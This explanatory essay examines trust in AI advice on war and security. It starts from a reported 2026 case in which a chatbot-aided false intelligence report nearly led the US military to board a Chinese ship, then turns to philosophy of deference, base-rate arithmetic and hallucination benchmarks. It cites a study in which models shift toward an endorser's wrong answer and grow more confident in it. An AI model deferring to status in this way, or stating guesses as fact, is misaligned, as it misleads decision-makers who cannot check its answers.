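# Trust in AI advice on war, security and public policy, and how to verify the adviser's competence

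## What do officials ask AI systems, and what would trusting the answer mean?

General-purpose AI systems are language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, together with the tools, documents and instructions that an organisation runs them with. Officials, soldiers and ordinary citizens now ask these systems about war, security and public policy, and sometimes act on the answers. They usually cannot check an answer in full. Much like a minister advised by a general or an economist, they have to judge the adviser's competence without having the same expertise. A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows how such judgements can go wrong.

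### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN revealed that a false intelligence report, written with the help of a chatbot, had brought the US military close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The false report circulated that spring, during the American war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

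The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which cites CNN. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

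Four people told CNN that the military then made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked harder at the report only just before the operation. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the discovery to the analyst, which looks like a misreading of CNN's text. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

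All of this rests on four people whom CNN does not name. One of them gave the two most widely repeated quotes, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The second is one person's guess about what China would have done, and should be treated as one. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, reports that a defence official later said the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports, and that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one the government had built. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination is not given either.

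Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive quotes the chatbot's words, so the public record does not settle how the error occurred. The chatbot may have stated that the cargo was nuclear, or it may have written that the cargo might be, with the "might" lost when the analyst had AI rewrite the finding in the house style. The difference matters for trust because the two failures would need different remedies.

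### How widely officials use these systems

The analyst was doing what the department encourages its staff to do. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models. On 12 June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the number of AI users had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026), a rise of 1,775 per cent (Rogelberg, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, 2026). The 1.5 million users make up about 43 per cent of the workforce, which Michael puts at 3.5 million.

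Michael said that the 1.5 million use AI "every day". In a notice of 23 June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office said only that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform (CDAO, 2026), which would include somebody who tried it once in January. Fortune (2026) reported that the department was claiming 1.7 million users by the end of August, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform. The number of users has clearly grown, but how many people rely on the answers from day to day is unknown.

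Much of the work is routine. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT supports unclassified, document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. Michael's own examples were a job description and an annual report to Congress, which he said AI could draft in five hours where staff would need 200. Reports to Congress matter because legislators use them to hold the military to account. A news article from June 2026, *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, describes a short-staffed team that called its AI-generated report the best it had written in five years. That was the team's own assessment, and the article notes that it is unclear how the Pentagon reviews such reports for accuracy.

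GenAI.mil handles only unclassified data. The chatbot in the ship case drew on secret signals intelligence, so the analyst was presumably using something else. AI had reached classified work well before that story broke. According to unnamed people cited in The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles around the strikes on Iran. The command declined to discuss specific systems. Michael said in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "target identification" means something short of putting a target on the list.

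The people and systems that AI supplements also make grave errors. In late February a missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators traced the strike to an analyst's note that others had missed and to systems that did not exchange data. AI advice does not have to be perfect, but it has to have a better record than these people and systems.

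Civilian officials were also early users. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that summarised public and commercially available material (Fortune, 2024). Outside the United States, the evidence is more anecdotal. OpenAI found that a Chinese law enforcement official had used its chatbot ChatGPT like a diary to document an alleged covert campaign against dissidents abroad (Lyngaas, *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*).

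### Four kinds of question

Travel forms, cargo manifests and battle simulations have little in common, so an AI system's track record on one is weak evidence of how well it will do on the others. It helps to sort questions by what could show an answer to be wrong, which gives four groups: matters of fact, forecasts, recommendations and choices between values.

"What is the ship carrying?" is a question of fact, so it has a correct answer even if no one in the room knows it. Once somebody establishes that answer, it becomes the *ground truth* against which a tester can score the advice. Checking the advice depends on access and effort, because someone has to find the intercept or document behind the claim, see whether it supports the claim, and look for a second source. The officials who stopped the boarding needed only a closer look at the underlying intelligence, not a search of the hold.

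Nobody can check a forecast against the outcome when it is made. Defense Daily gives the hypothetical example of a student at a military college who asks an AI system how China would respond to an exercise to resupply the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. If the exercise goes ahead, China's response will show whether the forecast was right, but if the forecast is so alarming that commanders cancel the exercise, nobody will find out.

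Even when the outcome is known, a tester can learn very little from one forecast, because "70 per cent likely" is compatible with either outcome. With many forecasts, the tester can measure *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated adviser gives each of 200 claims an 80 per cent chance, about 160 should prove true. But a well-calibrated adviser may still know little. Suppose that one ship in ten on a route carries contraband. An adviser who says "10 per cent" about every ship is perfectly calibrated, but that does not help anyone decide which ship to stop.

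Waiting for the outcome doesn't work as a check on recommendations. In Michael's example, someone else has chosen the target, and AI advises on the best time to strike, given the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. If commanders take the advice and the strike succeeds, nobody can see how the same strike would have gone six hours later. Nor does the outcome prove whether the advice was sound or reckless. A tester therefore has to check the facts in the recommendation, score its forecasts where possible, and ask experts in the field whether the conclusion follows from those facts and forecasts, given the stated aim. That is slower than marking answers against a key, and the experts may disagree.

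Choices between values are even harder to check, and they are often mixed up with legal questions. Users of a military chatbot asked it about a second strike to kill two survivors of a first one, and it answered that the order would be "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey. Futurism reports that the story began with a post on Reddit and that a military source with access to the chatbot then got a similar answer. A lawyer can check the legal part of that answer against the law of armed conflict. But the commanders in the ship case believed they had to choose whether to risk a clash with China to stop a cargo of nuclear components. Two people could agree on every fact and every probability in that case and still choose differently, because one fears war more and the other fears proliferation more. Some philosophers hold that even these choices have a correct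 answer, but nobody has an agreed list of such answers, so testers cannot score an adviser on whether it chose correctly. They can still check whether the facts in its argument hold, whether it judges similar cases consistently, and whether it discloses its value judgement.

An answer can easily hide a contestable preference, because real requests mix different kinds of question. "Should we board?" contains a question of each kind, and a smooth reply can run them together so that the preference sounds as certain as a cargo list.

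### How a language model produces an answer

The prose sounds confident because of the way these systems work. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The system produces an entire intelligence report this way.

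The probabilities come from training. Developers first have the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Later rounds of training reward answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, such as the solution to an equation. Current systems also generate long stretches of working before they answer. Many can search documents and add the results to the text the model continues from. The intercepts in the ship case presumably reached the model in a similar way.

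A language model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure. It is trained on many official reports, but perhaps on none that list a particular ship's cargo. It therefore almost always gets a report's measured tone and jargon right, while the content may be only a plausible guess. Fluency is decent evidence of competence in human advisers, because someone who writes easily in the jargon of weapons proliferation has usually spent years learning the facts as well. A language model can learn the jargon without the facts, so its fluency is not good evidence that the content is correct.

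A *hallucination* is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. A false claim about the ship's cargo would count whether the chatbot invented the components, misread an intercept, or repeated a bad source without a caveat. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, had hallucinations in mind in 2024 when he advised treating the models of the day as a "crazy, drunk friend". Newer models make up less, as The Maritime Executive says, but they still make errors, and the error rate depends heavily on the system and the question.

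A scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in The Preamble, goes further and says that current AI has "no notion of ground truth". That seems too strong as a general claim. Predicting text well requires getting many facts right, and training on verifiable answers links a model's output to the truth on the questions it covers. The criticism is stronger for questions without such a link, and a secret cargo in wartime is a very clear example.

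### Deference and reliance

"Trust" here can mean *deference* or *reliance*. Deference is adopting an adviser's judgement because the adviser gave it, without being able to check the reasons in full. Reliance is acting on advice. An analyst who signs an AI draft after tracing every claim to its source relies on the draft without deferring to it. A commander who believes a report but waits for a second source before acting has deferred to the report but not yet relied on it.

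In the ship case, the analyst apparently deferred to the chatbot, and the commanders deferred to what they took for an analyst's report. According to CNN, officials found out about the AI only at the last moment. Until then, the commanders were unknowingly giving the chatbot's claim the trust that human analysts had built up over many years, so they could not judge whether the chatbot deserved it.

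Officials can over-rely on AI advice by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 security practitioners, warns in its foreword that misjudging what AI can do leads to too much reliance in some areas and to underestimation in others. The press will mostly report over-reliance. If the cargo had really been nuclear and officials had rejected the report because a chatbot wrote it, the ship would have sailed on and there would probably have been no story. Because press coverage is skewed in this way, we cannot calculate an error rate from a few alarming incidents among 1.7 million users.

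A decision-maker would need to know how often the system is wrong on questions like the one at hand, because a good record on drafting is little evidence that it can identify a ship's cargo. They would also need to estimate how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. An error rate of one in twenty is tolerable for travel forms, where a clerk will catch the mistakes, but it is far too high when a single unchecked answer is the only ground for sending armed men onto a Chinese ship.

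## When is it reasonable to defer to an adviser you cannot check?

Plato asked whether a layman can tell a real doctor from an impostor, and philosophers still debate the question. Most of their conclusions about doctors and expert witnesses also apply to AI systems, though some fit poorly.

### Why deference can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could perhaps gather the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to do so for all. Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B may believe it too, even if B could not follow A's reasoning. B's evidence shows that A has made the necessary inquiry and knows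 the subject. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes "consists in refusing to think for oneself".

Experts defer as well. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. Scientists repeat each other's experiments only when the result is important and something about it looks suspicious.

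Deferring to an adviser you cannot check is reasonable only if the chain of deference ends with someone who has the evidence. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chain ended with the chatbot. Each person had some reason to trust the step before, but nobody in the chain had evidence of a nuclear cargo.

Hardwig is fairly pessimistic about whether a layman can tell if the person at the end of the chain is any good. He thinks a layman can spot only the more obvious quacks, and can refuse to defer on grounds such as a conflict of interest or bad faith. Otherwise the layman can only ask other experts, which means deferring again.

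### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects to Hardwig's description of trust in an expert one cannot check as "blind". He asks how a novice could justifiably believe one expert over another when they disagree, and lists five things the novice could look at: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Officials face a similar choice when a chatbot contradicts an analyst or their own first impression.

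A novice can sometimes follow an expert's argument from premises to conclusion, which Goldman calls direct justification. More often the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. The novice can then still judge the experts indirectly by how they argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign and warns that well-coached witnesses give them too.

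The indirect inference is nearly worthless with a language model, which can usually produce a fluent rebuttal for whichever side the user asks it to argue. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that current systems can also generate a plausible explanation for an output that was already settled, so the reasoning a system gives may not be how it reached its answer. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), says that when a human expert writes an email or journal submission, that is some evidence that the view in it deserves attention, more so than when a language model writes it.

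Direct justification, however, becomes easier with an AI system. An official can keep asking it for the exact passage in the intercept, a simpler explanation, or the facts that would make its conclusion false. Marchal and colleagues want systems to supply this kind of audit trail routinely. But an official who has read and understood the intercept is no longer deferring on that point, so good arguments from an AI system help mostly by reducing how much anyone has to take on trust.

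**Agreement.** Goldman shows with a little probability theory why a crowd of experts may be worth no more than one. Suppose expert X asserts a hypothesis H, and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

P(Y agrees, given that X asserts H and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X asserts H and H is false)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio is 1, and Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. This can be true even if Y often disagrees with X. If Y sides with X 40 per cent of the time whether or not X is right, Y's opinion adds no evidence about whether X is right.

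Suppose an adviser is four times as likely to call a cargo illicit when it is illicit as when it is innocent, and the odds beforehand are even. If the adviser calls the cargo illicit, the probability that it is rises to 80 per cent. If a second adviser of the same quality independently reaches the same verdict, the probability rises to 94 per cent, but if the second adviser only repeats the first one's verdict, it stays at 80 per cent.

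If an official asks the same system the same question twice, disagreement between the answers is a useful warning, but agreement is weak confirmation. Asking a second system is not much better if it is shown the first answer. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested language models on mathematical, legal and medical questions while telling them that somebody had endorsed a particular answer. The higher the endorser's rank, from medical student to board-certified physician for example, the more the models moved towards that answer, whether it was right or wrong. Models that adopted a senior endorser's wrong answer also became more confident in it, and models trained to reason at length were about as susceptible as the others. An official who wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the first answer from the second system, though separately built models may still share errors.

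Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered their methods. AI systems pass professional exams too, but a pass is weaker evidence of their competence. Nearly everyone who passes the bar exam also has ordinary abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that two documents refer to different ships, but we can't assume that a language model has them.

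Institutions also support human credentials. Marchal and colleagues mention peer review, careers that reward truthfulness, and penalties for dishonesty. They propose *agent credentials* for AI systems, which are tamper-proof digital records of who developed a system, which version is running and what its main training data were. The commanders could have learned from such a record that a chatbot had helped write the cargo report, but not whether the chatbot was any good at identifying cargo.

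**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no salary, career or rival agency, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts the lack of such pressures in its favour. But its developer has interests and controls its training. A juror can find out that the defence is paying a witness, but there is no payment record to reveal a slant that comes from training.

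Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence, but novices who cannot judge answers in the field would seem unable to score an expert's past answers either. He answers that a statement only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An expert who keeps getting such questions right must have some special knowledge, especially if each question has so many possible answers that guessing would rarely succeed.

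An adviser's track record is much stronger evidence when the adviser is an AI system. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot research the track record of an expert witness, but a tester can put thousands of old cargo questions to an AI system in an afternoon and compare its answers with what inspectors found. The system must not have had access to those findings, because a model trained on the inspectors' reports may simply be repeating them. The record also applies only to the version tested, with the same tools and instructions. Goldman allows novices to infer that a proven expert's trainees are probably competent too, but there is no good reason to assume the same of a model's next version, because testing it is so easy.

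An adviser's track record is also informative only where similar situations recur. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that expert intuition is valid only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Inspecting cargo meets both conditions, but predicting how China would respond to an armed boarding of one of its ships does not, because there are few comparable cases and the circumstances differ each time. This is a reason to defer less to any adviser on such questions, rather than to prefer human experts, who have the same problem.

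### Should the advice replace your own judgement?

Suppose that testing has shown an AI system to be more accurate than the official who consults it. Some philosophers think the official should then adopt the system's answers outright, rather than give them a lot of weight alongside their own judgment.

The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* and earlier work what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Linda Zagzebski has extended his answer from action to belief. In her view, an authority's judgement gives people a *preemptive* reason, which replaces the other reasons they have. For example, drivers who stop at a red light because the law requires it still know that they are in a hurry, but they leave that out of the decision.

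Raz's main argument is that you can match a more reliable authority's track record only by never overruling it. For example, an authority might be wrong in 10 per cent of cases and you in 30 per cent. If you make up your own mind each time and then give extra weight to the authority's view, you do as well as the authority when you end up agreeing with it, but you return to your own higher error rate when you still overrule it. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right in 75 per cent of cases. People bet on green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right in only 62.5 per cent.

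In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) disagrees with Raz and Zagzebski. She thinks expert testimony is always one piece of evidence among others, though often a very strong one. I think her best objection is easiest to explain with Zagzebski's example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour.

Zagzebski replies that the patient would then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can notice the prescription is mad only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, which means weighing the doctor's advice against her own knowledge. *Preemptive Authority* discusses a similar case, in which an expert announces that it will rain millstones tomorrow, and grants that most philosophers would take this as a reason to dispute the expert's authority. The replacement view still has defenders, and *Expertise and Authority* (2019)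 argues for a version that avoids Lackey's criticisms.

Lackey also rejects the argument from track records. She says people would beat the rats if they followed the authority except when they know or are certain it is wrong, or find what it says highly doubtful.

An AI adviser that is usually better than the official, but sometimes badly wrong, is a good test of this claim. Suppose the official answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and the system answers 950 correctly. Of the system's 50 errors, 20 are gross ones, such as confusing two ships with similar names. An official who always defers makes 50 errors. A careful official who overrules the system 30 times, catching all 20 gross errors but rejecting 10 good answers, makes 40. A jumpy official who overrules it 100 times, catching the same 20 but rejecting 80 good answers, makes 110.

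Lackey's exceptions therefore help only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases where the official overrules it. Overruling the system always helps when the official knows it is wrong, because nobody can know something false. But an official who is certain, or who finds an answer highly doubtful, can still be mistaken, and it is hard to tell one's own certainty from knowledge.

Counting errors also leaves out how bad they are. If each gross error does as much harm as 20 ordinary ones, always deferring does as much harm as 430 ordinary errors, while even the jumpy official does only as much as 110. Raz's argument works best when the adviser's errors are all about equally harmful and the official has nothing to add. Raz states it for cases with "no other relevant information available". The officials in the ship case did have other relevant information, the underlying intelligence,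 and looking at it stopped the boarding.

AI advisers are a problem for Lackey's view because their gross errors can be hard to spot. Lange argues that human experts show signs of failure, such as hesitation or inconsistency, and that AI systems do not. That claim is too strong for current systems, which often express doubt. Testers have to measure whether the systems express it when they are likely to be wrong.

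Lackey also requires an expert to be able to respond to challenges, which suits the ship case well. In her example, an oncologist named Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. Matilda has not seen the scans and could not answer any questions about them. Lackey thinks Matilda may well know the diagnosis but should not assert it as an expert. An analyst who signs a chatbot's conclusion without reading the intercept is in a similar position.

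### AI systems as authorities

Lange applies this dispute to AI. He grants that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities because they are much better placed than their users to find the truth in some field, but he rejects the view that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons. Users who stop reasoning lose the skill they would need to notice a failure, and an opaque system gives them no reasons to replace their own.

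Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but to withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

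This resembles Zagzebski's view in that a user who finds none of the four defers, but it also requires the user to keep looking for them. Lange thinks that few current AI systems qualify for such deference. The closest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical trials and let clinicians second-guess odd results. A general-purpose chatbot is much less likely to qualify, because it will answer questions about almost anything and nobody has validated it across that range. On the public evidence, the chatbot in the ship case fails the first condition, because there is no sign that anyone had tested it on identifying cargo from intercepts.

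Other philosophers dispute whether an AI system can be an authority or an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, hold that accurate predictions are not enough for genuine expertise, which requires understanding, but that a human and an AI system together may have such expertise. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* also denies that language models are authorities, partly because nobody can hold them to account. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that it may be both a scientific instrument and something like an expert.

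Whether an AI system understands its subject matters less than it might seem to an official who has to make a decision. People rely on thermometers that don't understand heat, but someone has to calibrate them. If AI systems are partly instruments, the case for relying on them depends even more on their measured error rates. Accountability does matter in practice, because a human expert who is wrong can lose a reputation or a job, which gives experts a reason to be careful that an AI system does not have.

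### What a flag on a ship is worth

Even measured error rates are easy to misread. Suppose one cargo in 100 on a shipping route is illicit. An AI system flags 95 per cent of the illicit cargoes and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the innocent ones. If it flags a cargo, how likely is that cargo to be illicit?

A flagged ship has only about a 16 per cent chance of carrying illicit cargo, though many people would guess about 95 per cent. Out of 10,000 ships, 100 carry illicit cargo, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 ships without any, which is 495. So only 95 of the 590 flagged ships carry illicit cargo. Ships without illicit cargo are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

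The example also bears on the dispute between Raz and Lackey. The system classifies 95 per cent of all ships correctly, while an official who calls every ship innocent is right 99 per cent of the time. Judged by simple accuracy, the system is no authority for this official, who should ignore it. Yet its flag is very useful, because it raises the probability that a ship is carrying illicit cargo from 1 per cent to 16. The official can use this information by treating the flag as evidence, but would overlook how rare illicit cargoes are by letting it replace their own reasons. Replacement makes more sense if the system reports a well-calibrated probability of 16 per cent, which already takes that rarity into account.

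How much a flag should convince the official also depends on their other evidence. If a reliable tip had already raised the chance for this particular ship to one in ten, the same flag would raise it to 68 per cent. That holds only if the tip was not among the system's inputs, because otherwise the official would be counting it twice.

Whether 16 per cent is enough to act on depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose that a wrongful boarding is four times as bad as a missed shipment, and that correct decisions do no harm. Let *p* be the probability that the cargo is illicit. Boarding has an expected harm of 4 × (1 − *p*), and letting the ship go has an expected harm of *p*. Boarding is better only if 4 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, so *p* must exceed 80 per cent, far more than a single flag provides. A second flag from an independent system with the same error rates would raise the probability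 to 78 per cent, still just too low. If the second system were a copy of the first, its flag would leave the probability at 16 per cent.

The four-to-one ratio is a value judgement, so no track record can determine it. In a democracy, the people who make that judgement should answer to voters.

### When to check and when to act

A flag can be far too weak to justify boarding and still be an excellent reason to look more closely. Suppose that analysts can examine the underlying intelligence on each flagged ship, and that this check confirms 95 per cent of the illicit cargoes that reach it and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Counting a missed shipment as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful boarding as 4, the policies compare as follows for 10,000 ships:

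| Policy | Missed shipments | Wrongful boardings | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the system and board no ships | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Board every flagged ship | 5 | 495 | 1,985 |
| Check flagged ships and board those the check confirms | about 10 | about 5 | about 30 |

Following the system blindly is about 20 times as harmful as not having it. Using it to decide which ships to check removes about 70 per cent of the harm, and analysts examine 590 ships instead of 10,000.

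The table also shows why high stakes raise the value of checking. The checks prevent about 70 units of harm, or 0.12 units per flagged ship, so they are worthwhile as long as the analyst time spent on each one is worth less than that. If a wrongful boarding could start a war and a missed shipment could complete a bomb, both harms might be a thousand times greater. Each check would then prevent a thousand times as much harm but take no more of an analyst's time. Hardwig's scientists repeat an experiment only when its result is both important and suspicious. When an adviser's errors read just like its correct answers, importance alone should often be enough reason to check.

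However, a check is useless if no result could change the decision. If an official will let the ship go unless the probability exceeds 80 per cent, a single further flag that could raise it only to 78 per cent does not help, and the official needs a better check or several checks.

Checking takes time, but the delay does harm only when the evidence already justifies action. At 16 per cent, the official would otherwise let the ship go, so nothing more is lost if it gets away during the check.

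Boarding on a flag can be reasonable even at low probabilities if missing the cargo would be much worse than boarding an innocent ship. If a missed shipment is ten times as bad as a wrongful boarding, as someone might judge for nuclear components, the threshold for boarding drops to one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, and a single flag is enough. Boarding at once then has an expected harm of 0.84 wrongful boardings. A perfectly accurate check avoids that harm but gives an illicit ship time to escape, at an expected harm of 1.6 wrongful boardings multiplied by the chance that it does. The official should therefore check first if that chance is below about 52 per cent, and board immediately if it is higher. If the ship is three days from port, there is plenty of time to read an intercept first.

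A warning of incoming missiles may leave officials only minutes to respond, so they have to do most of the checking in advance. This means measuring how often the system gives false alarms, arranging for an independent sensor, and deciding what probability would justify which response. Officials who have done none of this will be tempted to defer because time is short, even though the adviser is no more reliable than before.

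## How much do AI systems know, and how well do they forecast?

Error rates are easiest to measure on factual questions and on forecasts whose outcomes are known within a few months. The best AI systems have improved so quickly at both since 2025 that most older assessments are out of date. These systems still make mistakes, and for someone who can't check their answers, the kinds of mistakes they make matter as much as how many they make.

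### What a model does when it does not know

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in business, law, health, science, software, and the humanities and social sciences. Models can answer each question or decline it. Claude Fable 5.2 does best, answering 79 per cent of the questions correctly (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). When the firm launched the test in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Fable 5.2's correct answers now exceed its wrong ones by 67 percentage points, even though the firm has dropped the questions that had become too easy.

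An official also needs to know what happens on the other 21 per cent. Artificial Analysis defines the *hallucination rate* as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + declined questions)

This is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly, instead of declining to answer, out of all those it did not answer correctly. A model that declined to answer all of those questions would score 0, and one that answered them all wrongly would score 100 per cent.

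Leading models differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon both have a rate of 4 per cent. Carbon's figure is for medium "effort", a setting that controls how much working a model does before it answers; at high effort, Artificial Analysis measured 11 per cent in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 per cent in September, a large improvement on the 92 per cent that Artificial Analysis (2026) gives for its predecessor. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 per cent in November.

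The 59 per cent is a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Fable 5.2's published scores imply that it answers about 12 per cent of all questions wrongly, which is roughly 57 per cent of the questions it fails. So the most knowledgeable model on the test guesses more often than it declines when it doesn't know the answer, but only about 13 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong. If a hypothetical system knew the answers to half the questions and had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, fewer than 4 per cent of its answers would be wrong. Someone who has to take the answers on trust may be better off with that system, even though it knows less. An analyst who will check every answer against a document should prefer Fable 5.2, because it gets more questions right.

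A low rate alone is not a reason to recommend a model either, since a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third with a rate of 8 per cent.

Developers' own figures can look very different. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent within a few hours. These figures could both be consistent with the 51 per cent from Artificial Analysis, because a rate calculated over all of a model's answers will be far lower than one calculated only over the questions it failed. Harder questions will raise either rate. Buyers can therefore learn very little from a hallucination rate unless they know how it is defined.

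AA-Omniscience has a section on law but none on military affairs or intelligence, and Artificial Analysis lists no scores for human experts on it. GPQA Diamond, a well-known test of 198 hard science questions, does have a human baseline. Experts with PhDs score 65 per cent, while skilled people from other fields score 34 per cent even with access to the web. Guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent. The low score for non-experts gives officials reason to doubt that they can check an expert answer by searching for it.

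Much government work involves reading long documents rather than recalling facts. The company Surge AI built a test of this skill, called GDP.pdf, from 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages. Models have to combine evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for marking the answers. In September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2 per cent of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A model could get this score while meeting most of the criteria. With about 13 criteria per document, a model that met each one 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get only a third of the documents entirely right. Meeting 92 per cent of the criteria may be adequate for background reading, but the share of documents a model gets entirely right matters more when one missed exclusion in a footnote changes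 what a treaty permits.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 elementary questions to 18 models to test the ordinary abilities that professional exams assume. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had already got wrong.

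On a single try, the top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of the four variants in a group four times. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8 per cent, ranging from 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 per cent would give it sixteen correct answers in a row only about 70 per cent of the time. It does much better because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong on nearly every try. Across all the models, about half of the errors were on questions that a model missed on all six attempts, and the rest were on questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question therefore exposes only some of a model's errors.

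People who answered the original question in each group, without tools, were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than the top twelve models. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed and then dropped the ones that too many people failed. Each person answered each question only once, so we can't tell from this study whether people would be more consistent than the models over sixteen tries.

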